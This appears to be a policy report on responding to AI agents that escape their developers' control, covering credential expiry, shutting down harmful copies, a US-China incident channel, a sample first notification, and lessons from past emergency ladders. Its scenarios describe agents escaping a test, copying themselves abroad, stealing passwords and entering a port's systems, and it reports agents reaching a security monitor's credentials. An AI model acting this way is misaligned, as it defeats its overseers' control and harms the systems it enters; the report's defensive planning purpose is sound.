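Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire. An agent with a one-hour password loses access unless another system renews the password, so responders can stop the agent without finding it. An agent that steals such a password at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. Expiry works only while the agent cannot issue new passwords itself, as one with administrator-level access might.

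When services depend on a model, a developer could first switch off the model's tools but let it keep answering questions. An agent that can no longer run commands or open web pages is much less dangerous, and a customer who only wants a document summarised may not notice the change. This would not be enough if the answers themselves were dangerous.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but responders can still act against the instances that cause harm. Suppose that 1,000 harmful copies are running and that cooperative cloud companies host 800 of them. If the companies shut those down and the remaining 200 double every day, there will be 1,000 again in a little over two days. The partial shutdown gives the owners of vulnerable machines about two days to close the route by which the copies spread.

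## Coordinating across borders

If copies of a runaway agent are on machines abroad, somebody has to tell the government there, and how it finds out may determine whether it thinks it is dealing with an accident or an attack. Its analysts will see stolen credentials, commands from foreign addresses and perhaps altered logs, which they would also expect to see from a foreign intelligence service. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

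A government's assurance that an incident was an accident means little without evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same. Suppose officials find a foreign AI agent in their power grid and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. The foreign government then tells them it was an accident. If a guilty government would say this 90% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time, the chance of an attack falls only to 29%.

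Now suppose the message also lists the agent's network addresses and the passwords it stole, including some the officials had not found. An attacker would ruin its own operation by sending this, so it might do so only 10% of the time. If an innocent government would still send it 95% of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 4%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a first message should contain facts that the receiver can check in its own records, preferably ones that an attacker would not want to reveal.

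### The US-China channel

After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for such messages. The White House said they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council used almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

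Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert.

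The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced warmer language about AI but no public details of the channel. Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account, which HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* relays from The Guardian. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

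The date of the next dialogue is less certain. One Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, put it on 27 November and named Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leads. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, gave only the month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. That meeting would be an obvious occasion to announce working rules.

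### What the two governments have left open

Those rules would first have to define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports LaRoche's argument that the countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The countries could start with the conditions for immediate escalation in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, such as a developer's loss of control.

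Bessent describes a channel in which each government reports incidents involving its own models. In the first hours, though, people often do not know whose model is responsible, as Hugging Face found in July. If a Chinese company were in that position, Washington might not know there was anything to report, and Beijing might not know whom to ask. The channel should therefore also let the victim's government ask whether the model belongs to the other side.

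The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel. According to the Taiwanese report, preparations for the dialogue are going through the offices that handle trade talks, which makes sense for arranging meetings. But trade negotiators cannot read an agent's logs, and a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt the contact just when somebody needs it. The United States is also still debating which of its departments should be in charge. The channel does not need to wait for Congress to resolve this, since a duty desk can pass on a warning without the power to shut anything down.

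The announcements also do not require notification. A government could maintain the line and never use it without breaking a promise.

### Three older arrangements

Governments have dealt with these problems before. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The International Health Regulations cover disease outbreaks. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

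| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety | An event that may amount to an international health emergency | None listed; "time of emergency" |
| Sender | The state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity | The country's national contact point | The head of government |
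| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | None |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident; then likely cause, the release, the weather and protective measures | Available public health information; then laboratory results, cases, deaths and control measures | Whatever the leader wants to say |
| If a state stays silent | No penalty; other states can ask for consultations or start a dispute | The WHO can ask about reports from other sources and may share what it knows | Nothing follows automatically |

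The nuclear convention is the closest model for the duty to report. It applies when a release is likely, so a state cannot wait until contamination reaches a neighboring country. It also covers companies under a state's jurisdiction. An AI version would require the United States to report incidents at private American developers and China to report those at Chinese developers. Both countries are already parties to the nuclear convention, so this kind of obligation would be familiar to them.

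Enforcement is weak, and states can opt out of the procedure that sends disputes to arbitration or an international court. Neighbouring states can partly make up for this by measuring radiation. Swedish monitors detected the Chernobyl fallout before Moscow announced the accident. They would have much less to measure if an AI agent were running on a foreign server with little visible activity.

The health regulations deal better with governments that don't report a problem. Each country has a *national focal point*, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from a doctor, a newspaper or another government, it can ask the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the available information with other countries when the risk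 justifies it.

Under the 24-hour rule, a report can arrive three days after officials first hear of a problem, because countries have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event and the 24 hours begin after that assessment. An AI version would need a much shorter limit, given how fast July's agents moved. Two hours from the declaration of a level seems reasonable for a first notice.

The Washington-Moscow hotline carried written text rather than speech, so leaders could translate and reread messages without mishearing a word. Operators tested it around the clock. The memorandum that created it requires each government to keep the link working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but it does not require either leader to write or answer.

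In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet vessels shadowing the American fleet could check this by watching where the aircraft went, which made the message much more useful than a general statement of good intentions.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Covering "unexplained" incidents would be valuable in an AI agreement too, because states could not then withhold notification on the grounds that investigators had not yet found the cause.

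### Coordination among allies

Allies can share more, and the European Union already has much of what they need to do so. Under its NIS2 cyber security directive, hospitals, power companies and other important organisations must send their national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Technical teams in the member states exchange details through one network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage large cyber crises, so they can develop a shared understanding of the situation and prepare decisions for ministers. EU-CyCLONe only coordinates, and each country still gives its own orders.

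An escaped agent would fit this system imperfectly. The early warning has to state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. If an agent broke in without being told to, both yes and no would be misleading, so the form needs another option, such as "possibly an AI system acting without instructions". Developers report to the EU's AI Office, while victims report to cyber authorities. Unless these bodies share reports immediately, they could spend a day each investigating only part of the same incident.

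The international network of AI safety and security institutes includes members from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Their staff have tested models together and are well placed to judge whether an agent is behaving deceptively, but the network exists for research and has no formal emergency role. Chatham House proposes giving it one and having it host cross-border rapid-response teams. The teams would start with allies that already share intelligence, because trust takes too long to build during an emergency. This seems right, although the institutes would need people on call at night, which research bodies rarely budget for.

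China is not a member of that network, and the wider groupings are drifting apart. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 and which now has 37 members. Neither could relay messages between all countries. But Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance days after signing a Pax Silica declaration. Countries like these could pass messages between the United States and China when the two are not speaking.

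Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements now for use in a crisis. Its main precedent is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, under the ozone treaty. The draft was ready years before it was politically possible for states to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, Chatham House recommends settling the scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, in separate modules that governments can match to the crisis. Existing bodies would do the monitoring where possible.

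Kigali shows that a finished draft can shorten a negotiation by years, but not that it can help on the first night of an emergency. Chatham House accepts that open multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency and values them mainly for the common language they produce. It therefore also suggests protocols that an institution can activate without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

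Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting and contingency plans. The first module for loss of control could be very short, requiring every government to keep a contact point open at all hours, acknowledge a notice within one hour, and save the relevant logs.

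### A first notification, and one day of using it

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American developer at 01:30 UTC on a Saturday and starts a copy of itself on a rented server in Singapore. From there it uses stolen passwords to enter the scheduling system of a Chinese port. The developer's monitor raises the alarm at 02:00. The message below is an illustrative draft of what the United States would send to China.

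| Item | First message, 02:40 UTC | How China can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The duty officer at the US contact point | Ring back on the number already on file |
| Level | Level 4, confirmed: a copy is running where its developer cannot stop it | Ask which trigger it met |
| What happened | An AI agent left a company's test and copied itself to a server in Singapore | Ask Singapore |
| Effect on the receiver | It has been in the port's scheduling system since 01:45, from a listed network address | Search the port's own logs |
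| Who can stop it | The cloud company in Singapore; the copy is still running | Ask Singapore |
| Who directed it | Nobody in the US government; nobody at the company, as far as is known | Not possible yet |
| Request | Block the address, save the logs, acknowledge within an hour | Not needed |
| Unknown | Whether there are other copies | Look for similar activity elsewhere |
| Sealed evidence | A digital fingerprint of the developer's saved logs | Compare it with the logs later |
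| Next message | 06:00 UTC, or sooner if the level changes | See whether it arrives |

The digital fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The United States can therefore keep the logs private on the first night and show them later to an investigator both sides accept. The investigator can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the logs since that night, but not to tell whether the developer falsified them before sealing them.

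The message leaves out how the agent broke in, what else the model can do, and the model's name, because the port can protect itself without them. The message also needs an agreed translation of every fixed term, so that recipients don't have to work out whether an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" are the same thing.

| Time (UTC) | Who contacts whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The monitor alerts the developer's duty lead | The lead sends a stop command and saves the logs |
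| 02:10 | The duty lead declares Level 4 and rings the US contact point and the cloud company | The copy is still running; the company's night desk wants an official order |
| 02:40 | The US contact point rings Singapore's and sends the first message to China's | Singapore starts preparing an order |
| 03:20 | China's contact point rings back and acknowledges | The port finds the listed address in its logs and blocks it |
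| 04:40 | The US officer declares Level 5 and brings the three contact points onto one call | Two hours have passed since the request to Singapore |
| 05:10 | Singapore orders the cloud company to save a sealed copy of the disk and disconnect the server | Singapore confirms this to the US and China separately |
| 06:00 | The US sends its promised update, with the full list of stolen passwords | The port replaces them |
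| 08:30 | China reports a connection from an address that was not on the list | The developer traces it to a second server in Singapore |
| 09:15 | Singapore has the second server disconnected | No known copy is running |
| 02:00, Sunday | The three contact points compare records | The US lowers the rating to "Level 4, suspected" and the search continues |

This is a favorable case, because a contact point answers in every country and the order takes only two and a half hours. Even so, the US gains from telling China, because the port's engineers find the second server's address first. Singapore's confirmation at 05:10 also matters, because it gives China an account that does not depend on the US.

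If the port had found the intruder first, China would call the US and Singapore to ask whether they recognised the address. The same form would work, with more items marked "unknown".

### The case for keeping quiet

The most serious objection is that a notification gives away secrets. A network address can reveal what one government knows about another's systems. Worse, if a copy of a frontier model were running on a server in a rival country, telling the rival where it is could amount to handing over the model. Officials would have a strong reason to say nothing and hope the copy stopped by itself.

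Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The nuclear convention also offers some help, because it allows a state to mark information as confidential. This is enough in most cases, since the receiver needs addresses and times more than it needs the model's design. The exception is the model on a rival's server. The notifying government must either risk theft of the model or leave an uncontrolled copy that the host may find anyway and, having had no warning, would have every reason to consider hostile. Notifying the host is probably still the better choice once a copy is running, but a government should decide this beforehand, because the officials on duty will be tempted to delay.

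A hostile government could also use the channel to deceive. It might describe a real attack as an accident to delay retaliation, or send false alarms to see how the other side reacts. Suspicion is already high. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", as Frudd reports. An American official who held that view might well dismiss a Chinese message reporting an accident.

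The receiver can act on the message without believing it, by blocking the listed addresses while its own investigators work out who was responsible. An agreement should state that acknowledging a notice does not mean accepting the sender's explanation or giving up any right to respond. It should also discourage requests that would weaken the receiver if the message were false, such as asking it to switch off its defences. Chatham House recommends joint investigations to establish who caused a crisis, though it accepts that hardly any finding will convince everyone. Checking is easier when a third country holds some of the evidence, as Singapore does in the invented case.

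The last worry is that nobody will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that depends on senior politicians is likely to fail in the same way, because refusing a call is an easy way to show displeasure.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Routine use of the channel is probably the best protection against a notice going unanswered. Duty officers who exchange a test message every day and a minor Level 3 notice every few weeks will find the first serious notice less strange, and refusing to acknowledge it would be a visible change. Keeping the channel at working level also allows engineers to take practical steps, such as blocking an address, while ministers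 remain angry in public.

Technical contacts can provide a second route. Chatham House notes that during WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak, experts in different countries could work together outside the constraints of ordinary diplomacy. If no acknowledgement arrives within an hour, the sender should try those contacts and then a third government. The sender should also start any measures it can carry out alone, because waiting for a rival's reply would let the rival control the plan's timing.

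## How other emergency ladders worked in real emergencies

Nuclear operators, health agencies, missile-warning centres and asteroid observers have all used their escalation ladders in real incidents, and official inquiries have examined most of the results. This section compares the cases by asking whether the trigger fired in time, whether the named authority acted, whether other people responded to the declared level, and whether the stand-down was orderly.

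### Fukushima's rating and its evacuation

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Officials rated the accident for the public on INES, the seven-level international scale, and used a separate system, under Japan's nuclear emergency law, to order people to leave or stay indoors.

| Date in 2011 | Public rating | Orders to residents |
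|---|---|---|
| 11 March | None yet | Leave within 3 km of the plant |
| 12 March | Level 4 | Leave within 10 km, then within 20 km |
| 15 March | Level 4 | Stay indoors between 20 and 30 km |
| 18 March | Level 5 | No change |
| 12 April | Level 7 | No change |
| 22 April | Level 7 | Leave Iitate and other places to the north-west within about a month |

Fukushima's INES rating came far too late. *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reported the second rating a week after the tsunami and six days after the 20 km evacuation order. The top rating, level 7, came 25 days later. Each level represents a tenfold increase in severity, so the change from 5 to 7 was roughly a hundredfold correction.

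The timing of the level 7 rating was also misleading, because anyone following the number alone would have thought the accident was getting much worse. On 12 April the IAEA (2011) saw early signs of recovery in some of the plant's functions. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan had to explain, in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, that nothing at the plant had changed in the previous few days and that radiation nearby was slowly falling. The government had new information about how much radioactive material had escaped, which was about a tenth of the Chernobyl release according to the industry ministry's briefing, *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (METI, 2011). It had also started to count the three reactors as one event, as NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* reports.

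Few decisions seem to have depended on the rating. On 16 March, when the accident was still rated Level 4, the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km away, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. American officials had made their own estimates of the danger.

The evacuation orders had a better trigger because it was based on plant conditions that staff could observe. The operator reported the loss of power within minutes of the tsunami and the loss of emergency cooling about an hour later. The prime minister, who was the named authority, took more than two hours after the second report to declare an emergency. About half an hour before the national evacuation order, the prefecture acted on its own and told people within 2 km to leave.

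After that the orders came quickly, but they often failed to reach people or sent them the wrong way. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first national order came. The zones were circles, but the wind carried much of the fallout north-west, beyond them, and some evacuees moved into the fallout. The order to leave Iitate came 38 days after the main release in its direction. The inquiry also found that about 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March, most of them during or after poorly planned evacuations.

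Officials had to abandon the plan's local command post on 15 March because it was only about 5 km from the reactors and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. Anyone planning for AI incidents should be particularly worried about the equivalent mistake, which would be to run the response on a chat service or login system that the agent can read. OpenAI's agents reached the credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

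### The influenza pandemic of 2009

WHO had a six-phase ladder for influenza when a new strain, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. It declared an international emergency on 25 April, after the first of its expert committee's nine meetings, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. It had moved to Phase 5 by the end of April, and it moved to Phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June.

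WHO's pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Most people who caught H1N1 never needed hospital care, so the highest phase applied to a disease that many experienced as ordinary flu. An outside review committee criticised the lack of any consistent measure of severity and found that the ladder had more phases than distinct responses (WHO, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2011). WHO had added to the confusion by publishing a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" and later changing some of its web pages without explanation.

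Some governments had signed vaccine purchase contracts that took effect at Phase 6, so critics accused WHO of rushing to that phase to enrich vaccine makers. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence, and found that WHO had delayed until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The contracts still show a hazard for anyone who designs levels, because they tied large purchases to a phase that did not measure severity. An AI incident level could trigger similar obligations if insurers or cloud customers wrote it into their contracts.

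The charge of exaggeration also relied partly on hindsight. Of 899 patients hospitalized in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, a panel of US presidential advisers described a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the actual death toll, but countries had to order vaccine before anyone could know that.

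WHO's motives during the 2009 H1N1 outbreak were better than its procedure. It consulted only some members of its Emergency Committee before moving from Phase 4 to Phase 5 of its pandemic alert scale, and it kept the members' names secret until the emergency ended in August 2010. WHO wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy led people to suspect that it was hiding conflicts of interest. A plan for AI incidents will also need technical advisers, many of whom will have worked for frontier developers or own shares in them. Publishing the advisers' names and interests beforehand would remove one easy ground for criticism.

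The committee suggested three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic) and a separate measure of severity, reported with the level of confidence in the estimate. This supports using few levels and rating confidence separately. It is harder to reconcile with an AI ladder based on control, because the degree of control, like the spread of a disease, doesn't measure harm. Everyone who is told the level therefore also needs the duty officer's separate report of harm.

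### Ebola and the fear of another false alarm

Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). By May 2015, more than 11,000 people had died.

Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings to headquarters, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had raised the alarm publicly. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO's member states had requested, found that the staff warnings either never reached senior leaders or did not persuade them. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the economic damage a declaration would do. Some national authorities at first denied how large the outbreak was. The panel also cited the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1.

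That last cause links the two cases, because officials who have been mocked for one alarm may hesitate over the next. The simple comparison of *C* and *L* leaves out this harm from false alarms. This risk is also a reason to judge a declaration by what the officer knew at the time. A plan could state that no one will face discipline for a declaration that met the written trigger but turned out to be unnecessary.

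Some of the fear about trade was justified. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures that went beyond WHO's advice, which made it harder to get staff and supplies to the affected countries. Other countries did respond to the declaration, but partly in ways that punished those that had reported cases. The panel asked for sanctions against such measures. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) called agreement among states unlikely and argued that WHO and the affected countries had failed to keep their side of the bargain, which gave other states a reason to ignore the travel rules. An AI plan could face the same problem if the first country to report an escaped agent found its companies cut off from foreign networks.

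The panel also blamed the ladder itself, because WHO could declare only a full emergency or nothing. It recommended an intermediate level that would alert other countries and convene the expert committee earlier. WHO referred the idea to a further review.

### COVID-19 and the new top level

The ladder still had no middle level when WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus. Its members split about evenly on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and several of those who thought it was too early objected to having only a yes-or-no choice. The director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January, by which time confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800.

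An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but it was much more critical of how governments responded to the declaration. The declaration was the highest alarm WHO could legally raise, yet many governments did little in response during February, which the panel called a lost month. Many took stronger measures only after 11 March, when the director-general described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the International Health Regulations. WHO lost at most eight days in deciding to declare, and governments then lost about six weeks in responding, so an earlier declaration alone might have helped very little.

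WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had. The amendments create a *pandemic emergency*, a level above the ordinary international emergency. The director-general can declare it for a communicable disease when four conditions hold:

1. the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
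2. it exceeds those countries' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so
3. it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
4. it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving all of government and society

This fixes two of the older faults. "Pandemic" now has a legal meaning, so governments no longer have to guess whether the word changes anything. The second condition also accounts for severity, which the 2009 phases did not. A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the director-general can act before hospitals are full. Each country must also designate an authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, which partly addresses the 2011 finding that some national contact offices lacked the power to pass on information in time.

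The new level does not fix what went wrong in January 2020 or with Ebola, because in both cases officials hesitated at the threshold below it. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, but the final text leaves it out. The Regulations also attach much the same duties to both levels. A separate pandemic agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, is meant to add more, including a share of manufacturers' vaccines for WHO to distribute. Before adding a level to an AI ladder, designers should find out where officers have been hesitating.

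### Two false missile alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system, and the false attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at the command that controlled American nuclear bombers. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and called off the alert within minutes.

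At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a civil warning officer for the state of Hawaii sent a message to phones and broadcasters across the islands that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The shift supervisor had started a drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission's final report, as relayed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the officer missed or misunderstood the words that marked it as a drill and believed the threat was real. This finding depends largely on the officer's written statement, because he refused to speak to the investigators.

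His colleagues soon learned of the mistake when they received the alert on their own phones, and they began to cancel it at 8:10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). The cancellation stopped the message from reaching more phones but did not correct it on those that already had it. The agency announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. A missile from North Korea would have landed after about 20 minutes, so many people learned that they were safe when none arrived.

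| Check | 1979 | Hawaii, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping drills apart from live systems | Failed: exercise data reached the live displays | Failed: the officer took the drill for an attack |
| Confirmation before the alert went out | Several centres saw the same false data | Failed: the software asked whether he was sure, and he was |
| A second person's approval | Officers conferred before going further | Missing |
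| An independent source | Worked: the sensor stations saw no missiles | Worked: the US military's Pacific Command quickly found no threat |
| A prepared correction | Not needed for the public | Missing |

The checks that worked used information from outside the faulty system. Asking the same officer or the same computer again added nothing. In an AI incident, a cloud company's own network records could provide this outside information.

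In Hawaii's false alert, the slowest step was the correction. Officials had to write a message and work out whether they had permission to send it, while people hid in bathtubs and called their families to say goodbye. Next TV's *FCC* reports the regulator's preliminary finding that the state had no plan for what to do after a false alarm. The state's inquiry blamed management controls, software design and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

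Hawaii then required two people to approve every alert, including tests (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert*, 2018). The rule would probably have stopped the January message, though it would also delay real alerts somewhat. It is less useful for corrections. A correction also needs a check, because a false all-clear during an attack would be worse than a false alarm, but one call to Pacific Command would be enough. With that call and a prewritten message, Hawaii could have sent the correction within about five minutes. An AI plan should likewise include a prewritten withdrawal notice for each level.

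After 1979 the US military built a separate testing facility to keep exercise data out of the live system. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false alarms, and staff again checked the sensors and found no attack. The separate facility had removed one cause of false alarms, while checking the sensors also worked against a cause nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI's on-call staff made the opposite mistake in June 2026, when they treated real signs of trouble as part of a test. They needed a written description of what the test allowed, so that they would treat anything beyond it as real trouble. A label on the test traffic would not have helped much, since the traffic did come from a test.

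### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In the most recent case, the ladder came closest to working as designed. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

Astronomers had agreed on a trigger for warnings years before asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculate that chance separately. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, is the source for most of the timeline.

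| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | All three centres put the chance above 1% |
| 28 January | NASA's planetary defence office notifies its leaders and other US agencies |
| 29 January | IAWN notifies the UN's space office and the group that plans space missions against asteroids |
| 30 January | The UN office notifies member states |
| 18 February | The chance peaks at 3.1% on NASA's figures |
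| 20 February | It falls well below 1% |
| 24 February | IAWN puts it at 0.004% and issues its final notice |

This was IAWN's first such warning outside an exercise, and it came about two days after the trigger. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) puts most of what a government needs in a short table: the probability, date, possible region, size, likely damage, and when new information would come. It also warns that the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent", but was more likely to fall below 1%.

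A rise followed by a fall is normal for asteroids. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers about 1.3% of the line. New observations might shorten the line to 400,000 km with Earth still on it, and the chance would rise to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path is the same. Once further observations leave Earth off the line, the chance drops to almost nothing. (The real calculation gives some points on the line more weight than others.)

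Suspicion about an AI agent can follow a similar pattern. As investigators rule out harmless explanations, the remaining bad one looks more likely, until a single log entry rules that out too. Explaining in the first notice that this may happen will spare the duty officer some awkward calls later.

The stand-down was the most orderly of any case here. The rules required a final notice once the chance of impact fell below 1%, and it went to the bodies that had received the first notice. The network kept watching for several days to confirm the drop before issuing it, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

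The system also had weak points, several of them before the trigger. The Goldstone radar in California might have measured the orbit precisely enough to prevent the alert, but only if someone had texted its operators within about a day of the discovery, during the Christmas holidays. The astronomer who first reported the asteroid did not learn that it mattered until mid-January. NASA has since experimented with alerting observers at a much lower level of risk. The people who could have settled the question easily should have been on the list for an earlier step of the ladder.

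Staffing was also thin. Wildfires in January closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the American calculations are done, and forced most of the analysts to leave their homes. One analyst, Davide Farnocchia, happened to be in Idaho and kept the work going from there. Borzych calls his support "critical but singular". A plan should not depend on one person being available by chance.

The next step of the ladder did not work as written. The mission-planning group had reached its threshold to start work, because the chance of impact was above 1% and the asteroid was probably larger than 50 metres. On 5 February it decided to wait until the spring, when astronomers would know more. This was reasonable, because any impact was almost eight years away and the threshold was only guidance. But waiting was less safe than it looks. A later study found that a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid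 would have had to launch in December 2025, sooner than anyone could have built it. If experts expect to ignore a threshold, it should either be moved or require them to meet and record a reason for waiting.

The ladder also did not cover impacts on the Moon. As the danger to Earth disappeared, the chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3%, and such an impact might have threatened satellites. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor that risk, though observers did so anyway. New measurements ruled the impact out in March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

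Borzych's favourable verdict warrants some caution because NASA's planetary defence office commissioned the review of its own work. But the dates are public, three centres made the calculations, and the review records many missed chances.

### The cases compared

The entries are judgements, and some compress a mixed record into a few words.

| Case | Trigger in time? | Named authority acted? | Others responded to the level? | Orderly stand-down? |
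|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, public rating | No, a month late | Yes, on poor information | Little; other governments made their own estimates | Not applicable; a rating stays on record |
| Fukushima, evacuation | Yes, within about an hour | After more than two hours | Yes, where orders reached people | Slow; officials lifted orders area by area from 2014 |
| Influenza, 2009 | Yes | Yes, after limited consultation | Yes, sometimes more than severity justified | Yes, after 15 months |
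| Ebola, 2014 | Warnings came early, but nothing obliged WHO to act on them | No, for over four months | Yes, including with harmful travel bans | Yes, in March 2016 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | After a delay of about a week | Many did not for weeks | Yes, in May 2023 |
| Air defence alert, 1979 | False alarm | Yes, and checked it | Yes, within minutes | Yes, within minutes |
| Hawaii, 2018 | False alarm | One officer acted alone | Yes, with widespread panic | No, 38 minutes |
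| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Yes | Yes, within two days | Yes, though mission planners waited | Yes |

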